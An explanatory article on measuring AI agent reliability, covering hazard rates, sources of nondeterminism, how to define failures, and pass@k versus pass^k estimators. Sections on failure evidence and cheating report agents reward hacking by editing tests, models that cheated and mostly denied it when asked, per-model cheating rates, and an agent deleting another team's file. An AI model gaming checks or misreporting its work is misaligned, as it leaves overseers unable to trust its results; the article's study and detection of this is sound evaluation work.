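# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on long tasks

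## What reliability means, and why the same agent gives different results

An AI agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that passes the model instructions, runs its tool calls and controls when it stops. Agents fix bugs, process refunds and search databases, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Measuring an agent's reliability means estimating the probability that it will do a given job correctly, and how that probability changes as the job gets longer. Engineers have long measured the same thing for machines and conventional programs, and people who evaluate agents have begun to borrow their methods.

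Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one task, such as repairing a known bug in a code repository. Each run starts fresh with the same instructions, and the repair works six times. The next ten runs may not also give six successes. If the true chance of success is 60%, about one in six batches of ten runs will have four successes or fewer. An engineer would also want to know whether the four failures shared a cause, whether they happened early or late in the run, whether a second attempt would have succeeded, and what differed between the runs, given that the evaluator changed nothing.

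### The engineering definition

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *reliability* (2015) as the probability that an item performs as required over a stated interval, under given conditions. The conditions include how people operate the item, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance. So "60% reliable" is incomplete without a stated requirement, interval and conditions. For the agent above, the requirement is a working repair, the interval is one whole run, and the conditions are this task, this model and this harness. The 60% applies only if all of these stay the same.

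Software engineers use nearly the same definition, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains. They separate systems that run continuously from systems that act only when called on. For an on-demand system, such as the emergency protection of a nuclear plant, engineers quote a probability of failure on demand. An agent given a short task is much like an on-demand system, with a probability of failure on demand of about 0.4. An agent that works on one job for eight hours is more like a pump that has to keep running, where engineers want to know when failures happen as well as how often.

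Let T be the point at which a run fails, measured in hours, steps or any other unit of exposure (the quantity against which one counts failures). The survival function R(t) is the probability that a run gets past t without failing, or P(T > t). The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at t among runs that have survived until then. It equals f(t) / R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of T.

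The hazard is the failure rate among runs that have survived so far, so it can stay constant while the number of failures falls. Suppose 1,000 runs of a long task begin and 100 fail in the first hour, a loss of 10%. If 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the second hour, the loss is still 10%. If only 45 fail, the loss halves to 5%, and runs that survive the first hour are less likely to fail in the second than runs were in the first. Integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and R(t) = exp(−H(t)) however the hazard changes over time.

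In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ, and the survival function becomes

R(t) = exp(−λt).

A steady loss of 10% an hour means λ = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105 per hour. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ, or about 9.5 hours. Most runs fail sooner than that, which people often miss. The chance of getting through an eight-hour job is exp(−0.105 × 8), or 43%, and the chance of lasting the full 9.5 hours is only 37%. A constant hazard also means that a run that has survived nine hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun.

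MTBF applies to items that are repaired and returned to use, according to Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015). For items that are discarded after one failure, the term is mean time to failure. Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015) says that 1/λ can also be used for repaired items if repair leaves them as good as new. An agent restarted from scratch, with the same weights and a clean environment, meets that condition better than almost any machine, but an agent that continues after a failure, with half-finished edits still in the files, may not meet it.

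Real products seldom have a constant hazard over their whole lives. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes the usual pattern, called the bathtub curve. The failure rate starts high, falls over some weeks or months as defective units fail, stays roughly level for most of the product's life, then climbs as materials wear out. The exponential formula fits the level period. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on ageing equipment, calls the exponential distribution the most commonly used in reliability analysis.

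Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, proposed applying failure rates, mean time between failures and the bathtub curve to AI. On their account, an AI system is "better than new" after a successful update and ages as the world drifts away from its training data. They measure time over the calendar life of a product, and their worked case uses status data from services such as OpenAI's. Uptime is useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether an agent's work was right. Within a single run, the model's weights don't wear out, but the record of earlier steps that it must read usually keeps growing. The hazard could therefore fall, stay level or rise over a run, and researchers have fitted hazard rates to agent data to find out which.

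### What it is that fails

Hardware fails because its materials change over time, as when metal fatigues or contacts corrode. Bearings fail at different times because no two are identical or carry exactly the same load.

Conventional software doesn't wear out. A program that mishandles 29 February will fail on every 29 February and on no other day, and apart from timing bugs, running it again on the same input gives the same wrong answer. The randomness comes from the users, who decide which inputs the program gets and how often. Software engineers call these inputs and their frequencies the operational profile. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress, the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another.

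An agent's language model computes a probability distribution over what to write next, and each run follows one of many possible paths, so the same input can lead to success in one run and failure in another. Agents can also have fixed weaknesses. For example, two agents could both score 60% on a set of tasks, but one might have a 60% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Rerunning a failed task would help the first agent but waste money with the second, whose failures are much closer to a conventional bug. Only repeated runs of the same task can tell the two agents apart.

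### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of variation between runs is token sampling. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities, which depend on a setting called temperature, and then draws a token at random using those probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-support agent with four possible next actions, each treated as a single token. At temperature 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing. More than a third of runs would therefore not take the most likely action at that point. At temperature 0.5, the chance of looking up the order rises to 87%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring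 token.

In practice, runs differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. The best-known explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

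The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and that can swap two tokens that are nearly tied for first place. The order of the additions is affected by how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch, which depends on how busy it is. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He's team pointed out that a graphics chip repeating one matrix multiplication returns exactly the same bits every time. The size of the differences also depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared serving set-ups and found that the probability of the top token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in the common BF16 format, against less than 0.1 in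 FP16, which keeps more digits.

Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size remove this source of variation, but they run more slowly. With them, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical, and a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in its open-source serving software. That software also accepts a fixed random seed for each request, so that even sampled output repeats. Customers of commercial model services usually can't turn on such a mode.

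A small difference in wording can change whether an agent succeeds, because the agent acts on what it writes and the result becomes part of the input to every later step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software issues and examined where pairs of runs first differed. In one pair, run at temperature 0 on an issue in the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its new code in a place that broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the issue. Temperature 0 mostly delays such differences. For one of their agents, it moved the median first difference from token 5 to token 56. It also cut that agent's success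 rate from 31% to 20%, while another model scored about the same either way.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, gives an idea of how often this changes the outcome. Two of its configurations were identical up to the end of the first attempt, both at temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. If a task has success probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. So for 11.5% of tasks to flip, at least about 23% must have had some chance of both passing and failing.

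The agent's environment also varies between runs. Web pages change, databases fill up, and tool calls sometimes time out. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent any of this. Many benchmarks also use a second language model to simulate a customer, and its replies can vary because they are sampled too. Resetting the environment before each run is good practice but has limited effect. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that all started from the same state.

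Grading can also vary, even when the runs being graded are the same. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reran two agents three times with fresh environments and fresh simulated users, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for one agent and 0.7 for the other. When an AI judge graded a fixed set of recorded runs three times, the standard deviations were similar, at 0.95 and 0.79. These deviations are small, but they describe averages over a whole benchmark, where a task that flips to success cancels one that flips to failure, so they understate how much the result on a single task can vary.

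Making an agent deterministic is very useful for finding out what went wrong, but it does not make the agent reliable. If the bug-fixing agent runs ten times with everything frozen, it will succeed every time or fail every time, because each run repeats the same one of many possible paths. A reworded instruction or a different date in the prompt may well lead to another path, and across such changes the success rate would return to something like the earlier 60%.

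### Capability and reliability

An agent that succeeds in six of ten runs can do the task but shouldn't be counted on to do it. Capability is whether an agent can ever do a task, and reliability is whether it does it every time. Evaluators measure capability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. The two can differ widely. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34% of tasks in a single run. Given five runs, it solved 53% at least once and only 16% every time.

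Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and treat reliability as independent of capability. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, they find that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, but this finding depends on how they define reliability. They measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success. The six-in-ten agent scores 0.04, while an agent that fails all ten times scores a perfect 1, even though its reliability is zero by the engineering definition. Consistency helps in deciding whether a retry is worthwhile, but a person handing over work needs to know the probability of success, which can rise quickly while a consistency score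 barely changes.

The engineering definition of reliability fits agents fairly well. The formulas built on it assume that the hazard rate is constant, that failures are independent, and that a repair returns the system to its earlier state. These assumptions suit pumps and protection systems but may not hold for agents. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory and tool use make an agent's successive results depend on one another. Each method has to be checked separately to see whether it remains valid under that dependence or only produces a plausible number.

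## Deciding what counts as a failure and what to count it against

Before calculating a success rate, an evaluator has to decide which runs to count and which of those failed. Suppose a company runs a bug-fixing agent once on each of 200 reported bugs. In 120 runs the agent fixes the bug and finishes normally. In 12 it fixes the bug but crashes before it finishes. In 10 it makes the tests pass by editing the tests. An outage at the model provider cuts off 14 runs, and in the other 44 the bug remains unfixed. An evaluator who accepts anything that passes the tests and drops the outages gets 142 successes in 186 runs, or 76%. One who requires a real fix and a normal finish, and counts every outage as a failure, gets 120 in 200, or 60%. By comparison, switching between two common formulas (Wald and Wilson) for the 95% confidence interval around that 60% moves either end by less than half a percentage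 point.

### What to check

The agent's own report that it has done the job is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A clean finish isn't strong evidence of success either. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models in four harnesses. They recorded how well each run did the task and whether it was a "valid completion", meaning that it ended normally with work the grader could read. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 validly completed all 400 runs in the Codex CLI harness but scored 12 out of 100. In the DeepAgents harness, it validly completed only 53% of runs and scored 59.

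Tool calls are better evidence, because they record what the agent did. An evaluator can compare them with a reference list, but this penalises an agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route. It can also pass a run in which every call looked right but one had no effect. The evaluator can instead inspect the environment after the run. *MTBF Is Dead When Your Agent Self-Heals*, a tianpan.co blog post on monitoring agents, recommends checking whether the booking exists or the database row changed, whatever the agent wrote about it. Evaluators still need tool calls to detect prohibited actions. If an agent reads a customer's private file on its way to a correct fix, the final code won't show it.

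A check of the final state covers only what someone thought to test, so a patch can pass every test and still be refused by a maintainer. On its periodically updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

### Partial credit and severity

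Most benchmarks score a run as pass or fail. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also gave partial credit. They split each task into three to six subtasks, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and scored a run as

score = Σ wᵢ × (1 if subtask i is correct, otherwise 0).

One task is to repair a program that sends far too many database queries. Finding the cause earns 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the test suite 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries, but damages the data and fails the tests, scores 0.60. In a pilot with 19 tasks, the model Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.55 on the longest tasks but completed none of them.

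The value of a partial-credit score of 0.55 depends on who receives the work. An engineer who planned to finish the job by hand may have saved an hour, while a company that runs the agent unattended has received nothing it can use, and perhaps some damaged data. Partial credit is also not a probability, so it can't go into a survival function or into pass^k. It works well for comparing agents that seldom finish and for finding where they stop, but claims about reliability require pass-or-fail scoring.

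Pass/fail scoring treats all failures alike, though some do far more harm than others. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it fails often and harmlessly. Evaluators can account for this by grading failures by harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* does so for 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. It rates 41% as negligible, 38% as minor (a recoverable loss), 17% as significant (a loss that is hard to recover) and 3.4% as severe (irreversible or critical harm). The scale is usable, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents do harm, because a language model assigned the labels and nobody verified the events.

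The weights are hard to choose. If a minor incident counts 1, a significant one 10 and a severe one 100, the severe incidents make up 62% of the total harm in that collection, but with weights of 1, 3 and 9 they make up 25%. Few evaluators could defend one set over the other, so reporting the rate of severe failures separately is usually better than including it in a weighted average.

### Silent failures and repaired errors

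*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen kinds of failure that are hard to see from outside, several of which produce no error message. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text that a model can read at once, the earliest part drops out, and the agent carries on without any instructions it contained. An agent can also produce correctly formatted output that breaks a business rule, such as a refund above the permitted limit. An agent stuck in a loop may show up in the logs only as a timeout, which is easy to mistake for a network problem.

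An evaluator can estimate how many silent failures were counted as passes by inspecting a random sample of the passes. If a reviewer closely checks 50 of the bug-fixing agent's 120 clean passes and finds 4 wrong, the best estimate is that about 10 of the 120 are wrong, and the evaluator should lower the success rate accordingly.

The opposite problem is an error that the agent corrects before it finishes. A post on tianpan.co describes a team whose agent succeeded 98% of the time but used four times as many tokens as planned. A typical successful request took 2.7 tool calls instead of the one the design assumed, because the agent kept failing and retrying. This is one anecdote about an unnamed team, but it shows that a high success rate can hide repeated errors. The post suggests also tracking the extra calls and tokens per success and the number of recoveries per run, since these may rise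 before the success rate falls.

A repaired error counts as a failure if it had effects that the agent couldn't undo. A mistyped command that the agent corrects in its own copy of the code only delays the task. An email to the wrong customer is a failure even if the agent sends a correct one a minute later.

### Passes obtained by cheating

An agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Each such pass is a measurement error, because the evaluator records a success when the agent didn't meet the requirement. The size of this error now varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in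 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The intervals around these rates are wide because each scenario variant ran only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

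Subtracting these rates from a benchmark score won't correct it, because they come from Gray Swan's own scenarios and the opportunities to cheat will differ elsewhere. Some cheats also fail to fool the grader, so they don't raise the score. The instructions also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that when agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

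Evaluators have to find the cheating in their own runs. METR runs each task six times and flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them. Both human reviewers and AI judges miss some cheating, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in an existing set of coding tasks, which lets a program detect when an agent uses one.

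Once found, a cheat should count as a failure. With the outages left out and the crashed runs accepted, the bug-fixing agent scores 76% if its 10 cheats count as passes and 71% if they count as failures. Discarding them gives 75%, nearly as high as counting them as passes. This favors the agent more than it seems to, since an agent may well cheat most on the bugs it can't fix.

### The model, the harness or the infrastructure

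A crash in the harness counts against the agent, since the harness is part of it. It is harder to tell whether the harness or the model needs fixing. Zhang and colleagues tested models on a set of 45 software bugs. In Codex CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31%, but in OpenCode, MiniMax scored 63% and DeepSeek 32%. MiniMax's failures in Codex CLI therefore can't all be due to a lack of ability. No single harness was best for every model and benchmark.

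On the same 45 bugs, the ranking of the two harnesses depends on how abnormal endings are counted. MiniMax made 180 runs in each harness and solved the bug in 56 runs with DeepAgents and 55 with Codex CLI. But 10 of the DeepAgents successes came from runs that did not complete validly. If those count as failures, DeepAgents falls to 46 and Codex CLI stays at 55. Which ranking is right depends on how the work is collected. A crash after the fix is harmless if someone collects the files anyway, but an automated system that waits for a finish signal would never receive the fix.

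Evaluators also need a rule for faults outside the agent. In the pilot by Khanal and colleagues, three models ran on free accounts with a daily limit on requests. The models used up their quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, so the hardest tasks dropped out of the data, which inflated pass@1 by up to 15%. For example, an agent that solves 90% of 50 short tasks and 50% of 50 long ones scores 70%. If 30 of the long tasks are removed at random, its score rises to 79%.

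Khanal and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the infrastructure is part of the reliability of the agent. This is right for a customer who will use the same service under the same quota, but for anyone else it confuses the agent's reliability with the limits of the account it ran on. For their main study, they switched to paid access. The safest practice is to rerun the lost runs from a fresh start and report how many there were. Dropping them is risky even without a quota, because outages interrupt a larger share of long runs. If outages cut off 5% of the remaining runs each hour, they will stop 5% of one-hour runs and 34% of eight-hour runs.

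The evaluator sets any limits on time, tokens or steps. Khanal and colleagues stopped any run that used 120,000 input tokens or repeated an identical tool call three times within six steps. A run that hits such a limit has failed if the same limit will apply in real use. If it won't, the agent might have succeeded had the run continued.

### What to count failures against

A failure count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of work the failures came from. The simplest unit of exposure is the task. Counting tasks suits a set of similar tasks, but it treats a five-minute job and a two-hour job as equal.

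Failures can also be counted per step, but steps don't track the size of a job consistently. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, whereas software tasks that take people just as long need 15 to 25. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 runs on each kind, averaging 6 calls for documents and 20 for software. Its failure rate is the same for both kinds, whether measured per task or per hour of human work. But per 100 tool calls, it fails 3.3 times on documents and once on software, which makes it look about three times worse at documents.

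Tokens have a more serious flaw because failing often uses more of them. In one configuration that Zhang and colleagues tested, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of all tokens, and failed attempts accounted for almost the entire total. An agent that repeats itself for a million tokens before failing has fewer failures per token than one that fails quickly, so it appears more reliable. Steps and clock time share this flaw to some degree. Clock time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers, which is why METR does not report how long agents take.

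The time a skilled person would need for a task has the advantage of not depending on what the agent does. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The result measures the size of the task, not how long the agent will run, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

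The time people take on a task is expensive to measure, and the measurements are less exact than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to see how errors in the human times affect its time horizons, the task lengths at which agents are predicted to succeed at a given rate. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Comparisons between agents on the same tasks are affected much less, because the same error applies to every agent.

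### Failures per demand and per hour

The international standard IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, uses the probability of a dangerous failure on demand for functions that act only rarely, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for the rest, including those that run continuously.

For agents, the better way to choose between counting failures per demand and per hour is to ask whether a failure can happen when nobody has asked for anything. A refund agent that waits for requests can fail only when it gets one, so its failures should be counted per demand. If it gets 2% of requests wrong and receives 30 an hour, it will make 0.6 errors an hour. If traffic doubles, the hourly figure doubles too, though the agent is no worse. An agent that watches a company's servers day and night can miss an attack at any moment, so the hourly rate is the natural measure.

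Both measures are useful for a single long job. The customer wants to know the chance that this job will succeed, which is a probability per demand. To predict the chance of success on a job twice as long, an evaluator also needs a failure rate per unit of exposure.

### Matching the mix of tasks

Even a careful failure count applies only to the mix of tasks that produced it. If wᵢ is the share of real work that belongs to category i, and pᵢ is the agent's success probability there, then the success rate in use is

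p = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent succeeds on 90% of small fixes, 70% of larger restructurings and 40% of new features. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it will score 67%. At a company whose requests are 80% small fixes, 15% restructurings and 5% new features, it will succeed 85% of the time. At a company where those shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, it will succeed 59% of the time. The rates differ because the two companies have different operational profiles, and neither profile matches the benchmark's.

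Benchmarks seldom match anyone's profile because, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note, they exist mainly to compare and rank models on fixed data. Khanal and colleagues used 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length, which makes comparisons fair but doesn't reflect anyone's actual workload. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

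A company that has logs of past requests can use them to estimate each category's share, measure the agent separately in each category, and combine the results with the formula. The company can also run extra tests on a rare category where failures would be severe, without distorting the combined result. The shares need updating because people who come to trust an agent tend to give it harder work.

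### A failure definition for one agent

For the bug-fixing agent, a complete definition might look like this.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Success | The reported bug is gone, a hidden set of tests passes, and nothing else has broken |
| Evidence | Test the final code in a fresh copy; search the tool log for forbidden actions; ignore the agent's summary |
| Abnormal ending | Failure, because the company's system collects work only from runs that finish normally |
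| Partial credit | Record it for diagnosis, but leave it out of the success rate |
| Repaired errors | Allow them if they stayed inside the agent's own copy of the code; record their number and cost |
| Severe failures | Deleted data, leaked passwords or changes outside the project; report their rate separately |
| Cheating | Failure; a person reviews every flagged run and a random tenth of the other passes |
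| Time and token limits | Set them as in real use; a run that hits one has failed |
| Outages | Rerun from a fresh start, and report the number |
| Exposure | One bug is one demand; also record the skilled-human time for each |
| Task mix | A random sample of the bugs reported in the past six months |

Under these rules, the agent succeeded in 120 of the 186 runs that no outage affected, or 65%. Once the company repeats the other 14 runs, the success rate will be between 60% and 67%.

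## Scoring repeated runs with pass@k and pass^k

The company with the bug-fixing agent ran it once on each bug. The resulting 65% estimates pass@1, the success rate of single runs, but the company can't tell from it whether the agent would fix the same bugs again. To find out, the company has to run the agent several times on each bug and turn the success counts into a score. Most evaluators use pass@k (at least one success in k runs) or pass^k (success in all k runs).

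### Where the metrics came from

Researchers first used pass@k for models that write short programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit the metric to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen's team at OpenAI released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with about eight tests each. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% when given 100 attempts at each.

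Chen and colleagues also changed how the score is calculated. If an evaluator generates exactly k programs per problem, the score depends heavily on which programs happen to come up. They instead generated 200 per problem and averaged the score over every possible set of k.

pass^k came three years later, from customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents that handle requests for an online shop or an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. A customer whose refund goes wrong gains nothing from the fact that another attempt would have succeeded. Yao and colleagues therefore reversed the metric and measured how often all k attempts succeed.

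### Counting subsets of runs

Suppose an agent has run one task n times and succeeded c times. The number of ways to choose k of those runs, ignoring order, is C(n, k). Each choice is a batch of k runs that the evaluator might have made.

A batch consists entirely of successes only if all k of its runs come from the c successful ones. There are C(c, k) such batches, so

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

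A batch contains at least one success unless all k of its runs come from the n − c failures, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten. In 20 of them all three runs succeeded, and in 4 all three failed. That gives a pass^3 of 20/120, or 0.167, and a pass@3 of 1 − 4/120, or 0.967. Pass^3 can also be calculated step by step, as the chance of drawing three successes in a row, which is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 0.167. Software should use the step-by-step form because computers handle enormous numbers badly, such as C(200, 100), the number of ways to choose 100 runs from 200.

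If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k runs in a given batch succeed with probability pᵏ. The share of batches in which every run succeeds is therefore an unbiased estimator of pᵏ, meaning that it would average pᵏ over many repetitions of the whole experiment. By the same argument, the pass@k estimator averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Neither formula works for k larger than n. When k equals n, there is only one batch, so pass^k averaged over tasks is the share of tasks the agent solved in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this share as its direct measure of reliability.

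### Why the shortcut is too high

Many people estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k instead of counting subsets of runs. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025), an introductory blog post, gives the formula as (c/n)ᵏ. With six successes (c) in ten runs (n) and k = 3, the result is 0.6³, or 0.216, whereas counting subsets gives 0.167.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the difference to reusing runs. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing a run, putting it back and drawing again. Ten runs give 1,000 possible ordered draws of three. In 720 of these, the three runs are all different, and 120 of the 720 (17%) consist entirely of successes. The other 280 draws use some run more than once, and 96 of them (34%) consist entirely of successes. Their rate is higher because a successful run is still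 a success when it is drawn again. In total, 216 of the 1,000 draws consist entirely of successes.

If the agent's true success probability is 0.6, its true pass^3 is 0.216, which is what the shortcut gives for six successes. But an evaluator won't always see six. With five, the shortcut gives 0.125, which is 0.091 too low, and with seven it gives 0.343, which is 0.127 too high. The overestimates are larger than the underestimates, so over all the possible counts the shortcut averages 0.259, while the subset formula averages the true value of 0.216.

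The bias grows with k. For the same agent and ten runs, the true pass^8 is 0.017, but the shortcut averages 0.061, more than three times the true value. More runs reduce the bias, and with 20 runs the shortcut for k = 3 averages 0.237. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of agents in business software with 20 runs per task, gives both formulas, so anyone comparing its scores with another benchmark's should check that both used the same one. The matching shortcut for pass@k, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, underestimates pass@k because it overestimates the chance that every run fails. In the example, it gives 0.936 instead of 0.967.

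An unbiased estimate of pass^k from a single experiment on one task can be far from the true value when k is close to n, the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) computes a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with eight successes in ten runs, because only one of the 45 possible batches of eight contains no failure. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. If the agent's true success probability is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%, and the estimates would average to that value over many experiments. Evaluators can reduce the error by making many more runs than k or by averaging over many tasks, and standard errors show how much either helps.

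The formulas also give wrong results if n and c count something other than runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes software that counted unit tests instead, with n as the number of tests and c as the number passed. An agent that fails its only attempt but passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976. Another agent that fails its only attempt but passes 2 of 5 tests gets 1.0.

### Computing each task separately

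An evaluator with several tasks should compute the metric for each task and then average the results. Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs ten times on each of two bugs, and fixes one bug every time and the other twice.

| Calculation | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed 10 times in 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bug fixed 2 times in 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Average of the two bugs | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
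| All 20 runs pooled | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Pooling doesn't affect pass@1, but it lowers pass^3 from 0.50 to 0.19 and raises pass@3 from 0.77 to 0.95. Most pooled batches mix runs on the two bugs. A mixed batch often includes a failure on the hard bug, which lowers pass^3, and always includes a success on the easy one, which raises pass@3.

The same thing happens whenever tasks differ. Because pᵏ curves upward, its average over tasks is higher than the kth power of the average p, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. For k = 2 the gap has a simple meaning:

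average of p² = (average p)² + variance of p between tasks.

Pass^2 minus the square of pass@1 estimates how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. The average across tasks should weight each task by its share of the real work, as with a plain success rate.

### Two agents with the same average

In the earlier example, agents A and B both score 60%. Agent A has a 60% chance of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

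| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pass@2 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| pass@8 | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| pass^2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| pass^8 | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| Success on eight different tasks in a row, picked at random | 0.017 | 0.017 |

With eight attempts at each task, agent A will solve nearly every task at least once (pass@8) but almost none every time (pass^8). Agent B will solve the same tasks on every attempt. The gap between pass@8 and pass^8 is 0.98 for A and zero for B, so a wide gap means that much of the result depends on luck between attempts at the same task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with three runs. An agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has a pass@3 of 1 and a pass^3 of 0, while an agent that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and fails the rest scores one third on both.

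The last row of the table shows that pass^k is not the chance of serving k customers in a row without a failure, though people often read it that way. Eight customers usually bring eight different tasks. If those tasks are drawn at random, agent B fails as soon as it gets one it can't do, so its chance of completing all eight is 0.6⁸, the same as agent A's. *AgentWorld* misreads its 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row are all satisfied. Schmid makes the opposite mistake when he cubes an overall success rate of 70% to get a 34% chance of handling three consecutive flight changes. That is a fair estimate for three unrelated requests, but it isn't pass^3, which could be anywhere from 34% to 70% depending on how much the requests differ in difficulty.

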